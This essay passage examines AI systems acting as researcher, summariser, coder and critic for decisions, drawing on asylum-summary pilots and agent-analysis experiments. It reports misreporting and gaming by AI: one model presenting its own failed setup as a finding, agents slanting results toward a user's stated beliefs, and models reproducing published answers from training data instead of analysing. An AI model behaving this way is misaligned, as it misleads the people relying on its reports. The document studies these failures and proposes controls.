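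In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The paper still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit for other models too low, so 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and someone who read only the report could easily have believed it.

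Newer models still fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that all six models failed to meet Epoch's employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

This is a small set of tasks from one organisation, and they require more than a bounded researcher would have to do. In the October round, models generally did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. That supports giving the assistant a precise search and leaving a person to decide which results matter. GPT-6 Astra misread its own faulty experiment, which is also a reason not to rely on an assistant to judge its own choice of evidence.

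### Controls for the researcher's role

The controls for this role must let people see what the agent discarded. The other controls depend on a search log, which should list every query, the results returned, the pages the agent opened and the point at which it stopped. The software should write the log during the search, because an account the model writes afterwards is just more model output. With the log, a librarian or colleague can see in a few minutes, for example, that all nine queries contained the word "benefit".

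The assistant should also list the studies it rejected and why. The reasons are useful only if a person sets the criteria beforehand, for example that a study must cover adults with pneumonia who were transferred between hospitals and compare them with patients who stayed. Anyone can then check a reason such as "children only" against the study, but if the reason is "less relevant", a person should read the study. Readers can use the list to detect a slanted selection, but only if the search found the contrary studies.

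A separate search for contrary evidence addresses that gap. It should run in a new session without access to the first set of findings, since early documents steer later queries. In the transfer case, the second search would look for evidence that patients did as well or better without a move, and for evidence of harm during the journey. A model told to find contrary evidence will usually find some, however weak, so the same criteria must apply to both searches. The researcher gives this second list of studies to a person to weigh, and leaves arguing against the doctor's plan to the critic.

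A person should read a random sample of the results the assistant set aside. Suppose there are 200 and a colleague reads 30 of them. If 18 of the 200 were relevant, the sample would miss them all just under 5% of the time, so finding nothing is good evidence that the assistant hasn't discarded relevant studies on a large scale. If only five were relevant, the sample would miss them all about 44% of the time. Sampling is therefore much more reliable for detecting a badly slanted search than for finding the one study that would have changed the decision.

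A doctor on a night shift with a deteriorating patient has no time for any of this. The hospital would do better to run the search in advance, have clinicians and a librarian check it, and keep a dated file of evidence on transferring patients with pneumonia. At night, the assistant would search only that file. If the file held nothing on patients over 70, the assistant would report the gap and the doctor could phone the intensive care unit.

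## The summariser: shortening the record

People mostly ask for summaries because they have little time to read the originals, so they tend to rely on the summariser's reading of the evidence even when they could check it.

James March and Herbert Simon described the underlying problem in *Organizations* (1958), a study of how companies and government offices work. Someone examines the evidence, draws conclusions and passes on only the conclusions. March and Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" because the doubts in the evidence disappear. The recipient can hardly judge whether the conclusions are right and has to trust whoever drew them. The person who first interpreted the evidence, even if junior, therefore has much of the influence over the decision.

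In the transfer case, "oxygen stable since midnight" is a conclusion of this kind. The readings behind it might be 91, 88, 92 and 89, with a nurse's note that the sensor kept slipping off. A doctor who sees only "stable" can't judge how far to trust those readings.

### Two accurate summaries of one interview

A summary can have a similar effect without stating any conclusion, simply through what it includes. Suppose a woman claims asylum and gives these (invented) answers in her interview:

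1. She ran a print shop in a provincial town and printed leaflets for an opposition party.
2. In May (she corrects this at once to March), police held her overnight and released her without charge.
3. An officer hit her that night and told her that next time she wouldn't go home.
4. In April she moved to her sister's flat in the capital. She worked in a market for seven months and had no trouble with the police.
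5. In October she renewed her passport at a government office.
6. In November a neighbour told her that two men had come asking for her by name.
7. In December she left by air on her own passport.

One summary might read: "The claimant printed leaflets for an opposition party. Police held her overnight, and an officer hit and threatened her. She moved to the capital, where a neighbour later reported two men asking for her by name. She left the country the next month."

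Another might read: "Police held the claimant overnight once and released her without charge. She then worked in the capital for seven months without trouble from the police, renewed her passport at a government office and used it to leave by air."

Every sentence in both summaries is true. But a caseworker would probably lean towards granting asylum after reading only the version with the two men, and towards refusing it after reading only the version with the passport. The caseworker has to decide how much the neighbour's report should count against seven quiet months, and the choice of details in each summary largely settles that question beforehand.

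A summary that called her account of the arrest "inconsistent" would be uncertainty absorption in March and Simon's strict sense. The caseworker would see a reason to doubt her credibility, but not that she had corrected the month herself in the same answer. The caseworker could get more detail from the model in seconds, but wouldn't know to ask about two men the summary never mentioned.

### The Home Office pilots

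The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a summariser on transcripts of real asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of two tools between May and December 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses an interview transcript into a short document. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries, so it combines the researcher's role with the summariser's.

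| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |
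| Doubts among users | 23% not fully confident in the summaries | 5% not confident in its accuracy |

The 23 minutes were a 32% saving, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Of the 37 minutes that the policy tool saved, about 12 came before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. These figures are rough, because staff logged their own cases and the ministry chose the offices for their availability. Critics often quote the 23% who were not fully confident, who were six of the 26 survey respondents.

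Technical specialists checked each interview summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. This protected the claimants, but because decision-makers saw only summaries that had passed the check, the pilot can't show whether they would have caught the bad ones themselves. The ministry could test this safely by giving caseworkers closed cases with summaries known to be defective and counting how many defects they notice. The published evaluation also gives no figure for the specialists' time, which an office would have to subtract from the 23 minutes if it kept the same check.

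The pilot did look at the effect on decisions. Reviewers scored a sample of cases from both groups with Calibre, the ministry's quality assurance tool, and a similar proportion passed in each. They attributed none of the failures to the summaries. This is useful evidence, but the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size. Even if reviewers had scored all 429 logged cases and half had passed, a difference of 11 percentage points between the groups could still have been due to chance.

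In *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, three barristers object to measuring the tools' quality by comparing outcomes. They argue that quality should mean how well the tools identified the material facts, which comparing outcomes doesn't test. The ministry also interviewed 11 users of the summaries, and none of them felt that a summary had influenced a decision. But if a summary left out a fact that a user never saw elsewhere, the user couldn't have known whether the omission affected the decision.

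### The rollout and the dispute

The policy tool reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reported that the campaign group Foxglove had called in 2025 for the ministry to pause the rollout of the interview tool. The interview tool became operational on 27 April 2026.

The next day Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, set out the government's position in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). He said that decision-makers can't use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding. He added that regular quality checks assess whether staff considered every document submitted to support a claim.

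This answer is stronger than critics sometimes allow. The ministry describes a tool that summarises and doesn't recommend granting or refusing asylum, as a summariser's role description should require. If caseworkers do read the whole transcript, an omission from the summary does much less harm. Many of them also heard the testimony in person. In a 2025 staff survey, 73% of decision-makers said they always or often worked on a model in which the interviewer also decides the claim. For them a summary is a reminder of evidence they already know, and pilot users described it as a refresher. Delay also harms claimants, and a tired person reading fifty pages misses things too.

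The barristers' main objection is that the ministry's two claims are in tension. If caseworkers must carefully consider all of the source material to confirm each summary, it is hard to see how the summaries save time. Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that, because the ministry measured the saving in minutes spent reviewing transcripts, the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record.

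That inference goes slightly too far. People read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and 49 minutes is long enough to read much of a transcript. The published evaluation doesn't record how much of each transcript people read, so it can't settle the argument. The duty to read is also narrower than it may appear. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) points out that caseworkers don't have to verify the tools' output against the original material. A caseworker could comply fully with the rule by reading a transcript quickly, with the summary's version of events already in mind.

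Working conditions make skipping more likely. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reported a survey in which 84% of 252 decision-makers said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, while 2% said quality. The ministry had also cut its target for routine checks from 3.5% of decisions to 2%. Only six of the 252 had used the interview tool by then, so the inspection describes the conditions into which the tool was being introduced, not its effects. Decision-makers under this pressure will find it hard to follow a rule to read fifty pages in full when a summary is already on the screen.

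### Error rates since the rollout

The evidence since April comes mostly from parliamentary answers and information requests, which Open Rights Group collected in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* in October 2026. Between April and July, ministry specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45 (22%). According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the specialists then examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203. Open Rights Group contrasts both rates with the pilot's 9%.

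The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the test changed. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. Illingworth found in the ministry's disclosed criteria that a summary now fails if it isn't useful for getting oriented in the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The form also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone can't fail a summary. Either of the invented summaries of the print-shop owner's interview could pass this test. So the newer criteria look more lenient on omissions than the pilot's, yet the failure rate was higher. With only 203 summaries, though, the 22% could be off by about six points either way, even if the specialists chose them at random.

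Most summaries now reach caseworkers without being checked by a specialist, a situation the pilot didn't test. Caseworkers can report faults to a dedicated inbox, but Illingworth found that it received only seven reports in four months. The ministry hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced in that time. Illingworth estimates about 70,000 from the average monthly caseload, but even if there were only 10,000 and 15% were unfit for use, there would have been 1,500 bad summaries. Illingworth notes that voluntary reporting always misses a lot, so some caseworkers may have spotted errors without reporting them. Even so, seven reports offer no reassurance that caseworkers are catching the errors.

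Open Rights Group also found that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April was about 42% lower than a year earlier, and the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Caseload and staffing also affect these figures, so the tool may have played no part in either change. But the figures show that saving 23 minutes on one step doesn't necessarily make the whole system faster.

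Outsiders have little evidence to check the ministry's claims against. The ministry hasn't published the prompt that sets what the model includes. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the ministry could withhold information about the pilots' evaluation. The ministry also doesn't tell claimants about the tool, arguing that the decision-maker still has to review the full transcript.

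More evidence may be coming. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the ministry has committed to publishing updated evaluations, and that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics. It also reports that both tools use GPT-4 and that OpenAI will retire it in January, though Open Rights Group identifies the model as GPT-4o, a later version. If the ministry has to change models, it will need to measure the error rates again.

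### Broader claims and altered framing

A newer model will probably make fewer factual errors, but its summaries may still favour one side in what they include and how they are worded. Several experiments have measured this tendency.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the original scientific texts. For example, the finding that transferred patients at three hospitals survived more often might become "transfer improves survival". Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases.

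These models are now old, but the newer ones in the experiment tended to do worse than the earlier ones, so progress since then may not have removed the problem. The failure matters for the transfer decision because the doctor needs the dropped detail (which hospitals, which patients) to judge whether the finding applies to a 71-year-old. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest testing models specifically for this fault and lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words.

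Framing is the use of emphasis and omission to shape how a reader interprets events. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured framing in news summaries from 27 models, using automated labels calibrated against 320 expert-labelled examples. The models' summaries often contained more framing than summaries written by people, and rates were higher in science and public health. Human summarisers also use framing, so a fair comparison for an office is between the model and the colleague who would otherwise write the summary.

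*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested summaries of product reviews and of media interview transcripts, which are closer to asylum interviews. It counted how often a summary changed the framing of its source, for instance from neutral to positive. Most of the models did so in 14.5–16% of cases, and the small Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. All the models were small or already old in 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

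*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models asked to edit essays for grammar also changed some of the claims. The changes were similar across models, so a model used to check another's summary may miss distortions that it tends to introduce too.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries with source texts, and Pastorino and Moosavi compared AI summaries with human-written ones. Neither comparison measures how much a slanted summary changes what readers decide. The Home Office pilot compared decisions, but it excluded the worst summaries and had too few cases to detect a moderate effect. A better experiment would give caseworkers the same closed case with accurate but differently slanted summaries, and let them open the transcript. It would show how much the summaries affected their decisions and how often they opened the transcript.

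### Controls and what they cost

Every control takes up some of the time that the summary saved. The table starts from the pilot's average of 23 minutes per case. The times for each control are assumptions for illustration, and an office would need to measure its own.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses | Assumed cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links from each statement to its passage | Invented or distorted statements | Anything the summary omits | 6 minutes, to open six passages |
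| Fixed headings, with "none found" where empty | Whole topics that the model skipped | A missing item under a heading that has other entries | 2 minutes |
| A "left out" list | Passages that the summary doesn't use | Passages that it uses but plays down | 7 minutes, to scan the list and read a few passages |
| Full reading of one case in ten | The overall rate and type of failure | Most individual bad summaries | 3 minutes on average |

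Together these controls would take up 18 of the 23 minutes saved. An office that expects the full saving is therefore probably planning to do without most of them. If caseworkers already read every transcript in full, as the Home Office requires, the links and the list should take much less time, because they point to pages the caseworker will read anyway.

Linking the summary to its sources is the obvious first step. The Home Office's designers left source references out of the pilot version of the interview tool to keep it simple, and some users said that this was why they saved little time. Links might therefore save some time, offsetting part of the effort they add. The barristers would replace the summary with an index, which might list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 of a transcript as mentioning torture. An index can also miss a paragraph, but the caseworker reads the claimant's own words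 in the paragraphs it lists, so there is much less uncertainty absorption. This requires more reading than a summary does.

Fixed headings work best when they cover both sides of the decision. For the print-shop owner, they might include "harm and threats", "events after moving within the country" and "contact with the authorities". A caseworker would then know where to look for the two men, the quiet months and the passport.

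A model that writes its own "left out" list may overlook a passage in both the summary and the list. If every statement in the summary links to a numbered answer, software can produce the list more reliably by including every answer that has no link. For the version with the passport, the list would include answer 6, and the caseworker would find the two men in a few seconds. The list could be long for a 50-page transcript, so each entry should quote the first few words of the answer rather than paraphrase it.

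The random sample helps the office more than the claimant. In one case out of ten, the caseworker reads the whole transcript and makes notes before comparing them with the summary, because a person who reads the summary first will tend to look for what it mentions. Based on the pilot's averages, a sampled case would take about 33 extra minutes, including ten for the comparison. If 15% of summaries were unfit for use, 20 sampled cases would have a 96% chance of including at least one. The office should also record omissions as failures, or the sample will miss the same problem that the ministry's current criteria miss.

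Another control is to show the summary to the person it describes, which adds almost no reading time for the caseworker. The print-shop owner would notice at once if the two men were missing. The barristers recommend this check for asylum claims. They are less concerned about judges using AI to summarise long correspondence, partly because the parties can correct a misunderstanding at a hearing. The check would add some days to an asylum claim, and an interpreter might have to translate the page. In the transfer case, if the patient is well enough to talk, the doctor can take a minute to read her the lines about her wishes and ask whether anything is missing.

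## The coder: turning a question into a calculation

The coder looks like the safest of the four roles because people can check its work. Anyone with the data can rerun a program, which isn't possible with a summary. A colleague can inspect every step of the calculation in the code, and automatic tests can compare the output with known answers.

Models already do much of this work well. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the original data and code behind 54 papers. It concluded from 221 tasks that such agents are becoming reliable at running established analyses. In those tasks, though, somebody else had decided what to calculate. A coder that starts from a question has to decide that itself or accept the software's defaults.

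### Choices that pass every test

Suppose the doctor in the transfer case asks how likely a patient like hers is to deteriorate on the road. The hospital has records of 400 transfers (the figures are invented). In 300 of them the oxygen readings are complete, and 24 of those patients deteriorated, which is 8%. The other 100 have gaps, and 24 of those patients deteriorated too, perhaps because a crew with a failing patient had no time to write the readings down. A program that drops incomplete records gives a risk of 8%, while one that keeps them gives 48 out of 400, or 12%. If the hospital sends a doctor in the ambulance whenever the risk is above 10%, the line of code that drops or keeps incomplete records determines whether a doctor goes.

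Both programs would pass their tests. A test checks that the code does what somebody specified, and 24 out of 300 is 8%. The test can't show that dropping the incomplete records was right. Often nobody specified that they should be dropped, because many statistical packages drop them by default.

Similar choices run through the whole calculation.

| Choice | In the transfer calculation | Effect on the answer |
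|---|---|---|
| Which records to drop | Leave out ambulances that turned back | Removes some of the worst journeys |
| Missing values | Fill a gap with a normal reading | Makes a sick patient look well |
| Default | Assume that risk rises in a straight line with age | Understates the risk at 71 if it climbs steeply late in life |
| Threshold | Count oxygen below 85% as deterioration, or below 90% | The lower figure counts fewer events |
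| Objective | Minimise deaths on the journey, or deaths within 30 days | The first favours staying, since nobody who stays can die on the road |

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had agents rebuild a published study of immigration and social policy. In the 1996 survey data, the number 999,996 in the household income column means that the person gave no answer. A program that reads it as an income still runs but gives the wrong average. If one household in a hundred gave no answer and the other 99 averaged 30,000, the program would report an average of about 39,700. The original paper and its supplement didn't document how to handle this code or three other choices about the sample. The agents' guesses differed from run to run, and the number of people in the analysis shifted by up to about 1,000.

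Models also make some choices habitually. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had GPT-5.2 test six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European share index futures, as 164 teams of researchers had already done. The model had almost exactly the coder's role. It was given a description of the data and wrote a program, which ran on the researchers' own machines. If the program crashed or left results blank, the model revised it. This loop would not correct a questionable assumption, because such an assumption produces no error message.

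One hypothesis was that market efficiency hadn't changed over time. Testing it involved seven choices, with 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,440 combinations. Over 158 runs, the model used only a narrow set. It almost never used daily data, and it rarely removed outliers or the opening and closing periods of trading, though a fair number of the human teams did. When the researchers recalculated all the results on a common set of options, the median human estimate was a fall of 4.8% a year and the median AI estimate was a rise of 3.5%. The estimates originally submitted were closer together, at −1.1% for the human teams and −0.2% for the AI.

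Huang and colleagues take no position on whether the humans or the model chose better. But if a decision-maker asks for the same calculation five times and gets nearly the same answer, this may only show that the model makes the same choices each time, and the decision-maker will probably take it as a sign of reliability.

### Sixteen versions of one trading rule

Hidden choices do more damage when somebody tries several options and keeps the best. For example, an analyst might use past prices to test a strategy of buying a company's shares when its managers sound more confident than they did last quarter, and selling them a month later. The analyst has to decide whether to leave out small companies, cap extreme returns, skip 2020, and wait a day before buying. These four yes-or-no choices give 2⁴ = 16 versions.

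Suppose the rule is worthless, but each version has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. If the versions were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56.

If the 16 versions were independent, an analyst who ran them all and reported the best one would have a better than even chance of concluding that a rule works when it doesn't. The actual chance is lower because the versions share most of their data and tend to succeed or fail together. If all 16 always gave the same result, it would be 5%. If they behaved like five independent tests, it would be about 23%.

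A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of versions, so each of the 16 would have to pass a test that a worthless rule passes only 0.3% of the time. This is stricter than necessary when the versions are correlated. The larger problem is that the correction depends on an honest count, because a reader who sees one version can't know that there were 15 others.

When an AI writes the code, it is easier to try many versions of an analysis. An analyst who writes each version by hand may stop after three. In an experiment reported in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent fitted 100 versions and chose one to report in about 15 minutes, for $1.68. The person may not notice that the agent has searched for a result. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code data on 100 people and asking whether there were any interesting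 patterns. Claude Code compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, a link between education and fewer leisure activities with a p-value of 0.019. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real link.) A dataset with only ten variables has 45 pairs, so chance alone would produce nearly one result that strong on average.

### When the person wants a particular answer

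Miao and colleagues tested whether a model would bias such a search towards its user's beliefs. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same data and question but varied one short paragraph that stated a belief, for example that immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent worked through ten rounds of ten versions, with its earlier results visible, and then picked one version to report.

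Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite results. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Shuffling the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it. The two sides' results were almost level in the first round and diverged as the agents chose what to try next. Their final picks widened the gap further.

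Reviewers would have caught few of these reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses. In a sample of 40 rated by human experts, 78% received a pass from most of their raters. Most of the analyses were defensible individually, and the bias came from which ones the agents reported.

Alizadeh and colleagues got a different result on a similar question. Telling newer versions of Claude Code and Codex to believe that immigration reduces support for social policy had no detectable effect on their estimates. When the researchers asked outright for results that fit the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates still hardly changed, but it reported that the hypothesis was supported in 90% of its runs, up from 10%. Codex did so in five of 20 runs, up from three. Claude Code mostly did this without loosening any criterion. Twelve of its 20 plans contained no rule for what would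 count as support, and it reported support in at least ten of those 12 runs.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a third experiment, which covered nearly 5,000 runs of four models. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical instructions and those that openly encouraged a search for support. Auditing the runs with a second model narrowed this gap but did not remove it.

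The evidence that a stated belief alone can bias an analysis is therefore mixed. Miao's agents had to choose one version out of 100 after seeing all the results, which may explain why belief mattered more there. Asking for a particular result is more clearly dangerous, at least with some models. A doctor who types "show me that the journey is safe" is asking for a particular result, even if she thinks of it as a figure of speech.

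The results also support limiting what the coder outputs. In Alizadeh's experiment, the agent's numbers were much more reliable than the conclusions it drew from them. A coder should return the 8%, and a rule that a person wrote beforehand should determine whether that counts as "safe to travel".

### Testing on a past the model has read about

In some of the runs that Bertran and colleagues rejected in their pilot, the model had skipped the analysis and reproduced the published findings from its training data. This is called contamination, and it happens when the training data already describes the outcome the model is supposed to work out. It particularly affects tests on historical data, which are meant to show what somebody could have known at the time.

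*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a 2026 commentary by Sury, a finance professor at the University of Texas at Austin, describes the effect on trading. It cites "Profit Mirage", a paper that tested trading agents built on language models. Their returns on past data sometimes reached thousands of percent. On data from after the model's training ended, the best agents lost half their performance or more, and many earned returns indistinguishable from zero. A group of Sury's students saw the same thing when their model "predicted" Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly, then failed once they moved the test period past the end of its training.

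An AI coder can introduce hindsight into a test even if it makes no forecasts. A model asked in 2026 for a rule to test on prices from 2018 to 2023 may suggest a sample heavy with chip makers, or a measure that later articles praised. The program would contain no future prices, so someone reviewing the code would find nothing wrong.

The cleanest remedy is to test only on data from after the model's training, but collecting enough can take years. Even a very good rule, whose average yearly profit is as large as the typical swing in that profit from year to year, needs about four years of returns before its average is two standard errors above zero. Huang and colleagues considered using a model trained only on text from before a given date, but the one they looked at couldn't correctly define a basic term such as the bid-ask spread. Instead, they checked whether GPT-5.2 had memorised the earlier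 study of human teams by giving it the first half of several paragraphs and asking it to continue. It failed to reproduce the originals, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can learn from a document without being able to recite it.

Sury recommends using the model for measurement instead. His students use models to score transcripts of calls in which managers discuss their company's results. The model rates tone, hedging and contradictions between the prepared remarks and the answers to questions, and the students then use ordinary statistics to test whether the scores predict anything. Sury compares the model to a ruler, whose measurements of historical buildings don't depend on the rents those buildings later commanded. A model asked about the wording of a 2019 call should be much less likely to draw on what the share price did afterwards.

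Sury accepts that the risk is smaller but not gone. The model's training data also includes later articles about whether those managers turned out to be honest, which may be part of why it labels an answer "evasive". Large companies are probably more affected, since more was written about them. Sury suggests giving more weight to less-covered companies when validating the scores, and checking whether the scores perform worse on later periods with thin coverage.

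Scoring also brings back the problem of versions, since somebody has to choose the model and word the prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that researchers who pick among models and prompts for labelling text can make almost anything look statistically significant, even if they use only the better models. The risk of wrong conclusions was lower with larger models but still substantial. Those models are now old, but a fund that scores transcripts should still settle on its prompt before it looks at any returns.

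### What a proof covers

Testing is also limited to the inputs somebody tries, while a formal proof covers every input in a stated range. Until recently, experts needed years to write such proofs for real software.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Anthropic, working with a company called Theorem, had used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it breaks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says the project converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds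 of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

Nobody has to read those lines or trust the model that wrote them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step, so the model has to try again. No comparable check exists for a summary or a choice of studies.

Claude proved a precise and narrow property. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check when run from any of 239 starting points with any input under 64 megabytes. The proof assumes a model of the processor and operating system. Faults can also occur in software below the part that a proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that tests of a verified version of zlib, a compression library, found a memory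 error in the software that ran it.

A program that never crashes can still give a wrong answer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Claude could prove that the Linux version of zlib follows its specification because engineers had published one. For the transfer calculation, a model might prove that the risk always lies between 0 and 100%, or that it never falls when the oxygen reading gets worse. Both would be true of the program that gives 8% and the one that gives 12%, so neither proof would show which program is right. No published standard specifies how a hospital should treat incomplete ambulance records, so a person has to decide that before a model can prove that the program treats them correctly.

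### Controls for the coder's role

Before the model writes any code, a person should write down the assumptions, covering the five choices in the table above, and what result would count as support. This record needs to be thorough, because Miao's agents still diverged when the researchers specified in advance the exact quantity to estimate. But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's full documented method, the results clustered around that team's original estimate.

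A written plan doesn't prove that nobody looked at the results first. If a model labels the data, a researcher can try 20 prompts in an afternoon and then write a plan that uses the best one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis that will run on the next model to be released, which nobody can have tried yet. A hospital can't wait for a new model, but a fund testing a new rule often could.

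The software should also keep a list of every version that ran, including abandoned ones and those from earlier sessions. Sury sees this as something agents can add to quantitative research, because they can log every branch of an analysis and human analysts rarely do. With the list, a reader can see where the reported result falls among the alternatives. Miao and colleagues measure this with what they call the m-value:

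m = 2 × the smaller of (share of versions with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it).

If the analyst ran 100 versions of the trading rule and only the reported one did that well, m is 2 × 1/100 = 0.02, and the decider should ask why the analyst chose that version. When the researchers applied the measure to human analyses of the immigration data, 40% of the statistically significant results had an m-value below 0.05. The measure depends on which versions are listed, so it can't detect a choice that nobody varied.

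Somebody should build an important calculation a second time from the question and the assumption sheet, without seeing the first program. If the two versions disagree, the sheet usually left something open. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) found that when agents rebuilt social science results from the text of papers, most errors came from methods the papers hadn't fully specified.

Agreement between two programs is harder to interpret than disagreement. Huang and colleagues found that four OpenAI models made similar choices, and in Alizadeh's experiment Claude Code and Codex resembled each other more than either resembled the human researchers, so a second program written by another model may repeat the first one's choices. A person should write the second program where the stakes justify the time, or at least write out independently how to handle missing values, exclusions and thresholds.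 Even then, a match shows only that both programs follow the sheet.

The last control is to change one assumption at a time and see whether the answer crosses the threshold that would change the decision. A person has to choose which assumptions to change. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a researcher asked Claude Code to vary the key decisions in a published study, with little guidance, and it mostly varied the form of the statistical model. For the journey risk, a list of assumptions drawn up by someone who knows ambulance records might give these (invented) results.

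| Change from the first version | Risk | Above the 10% line? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | No |
| Keep incomplete records | 12% | Yes |
| Patients over 65 only | 9% | No |
| Journeys over an hour only | 9% | No |
| Patients over 65 and journeys over an hour | 13% | Yes |

The last row shows the weakness of changing one thing at a time. Neither age nor distance alone pushes the risk over the threshold, but together they do, and this patient is 71 and faces a 90-minute journey. With only four yes-or-no choices, it is better to run all 16 combinations and show every result. This takes little effort with the same code that lets an analyst hunt for a flattering version.

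The hospital should prepare the calculator in advance, as with its file of evidence on transfers, so that the doctor enters only the patient's details. The screen should then show her the range from 8% to 13% and the assumptions behind each figure.

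## The critic: testing the person's draft decision

The doctor writes a plan once she has the evidence file, the summary and the range of risks. The model starts work as critic only after that. Suppose she writes: "Transfer tonight. Her oxygen has fallen since midnight and she may soon need intensive care." The model points out the weaknesses in her reasoning. The lowest oxygen readings came while the sensor was slipping off, and the plan doesn't account for the risk of 90 minutes on the road or the patient's wish to stay near her family. The doctor then revises the plan or keeps it, and records why.

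If the model had recommended a transfer first, she would have started from its answer and looked for reasons to accept or reject it. Writing her draft decision first means the critic tests her own reasoning. It also leaves a record of what she thought before she saw any output, so the hospital can later work out what the critic changed.

### Evidence for and against, with no verdict

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) makes the best-known argument for this kind of help. It describes two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you which decision to make, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you propose and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Most decision software works like Bluster. Adding explanations helps less than designers hoped, because the explanations justify only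 the recommended option and many people don't engage with them.

Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI" and illustrates it with a skin lesion that could have any of seven diagnoses. The software highlights three likely ones, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent colour change as evidence against. The software doesn't recommend a diagnosis, but cutting seven to three is itself a judgement, and a doctor may never consider one of the four it dropped.

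Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses "weight of evidence", which measures how far a finding supports a hypothesis. The usual definition is

weight = ln(P(finding if the hypothesis is true) / P(finding if it is false)).

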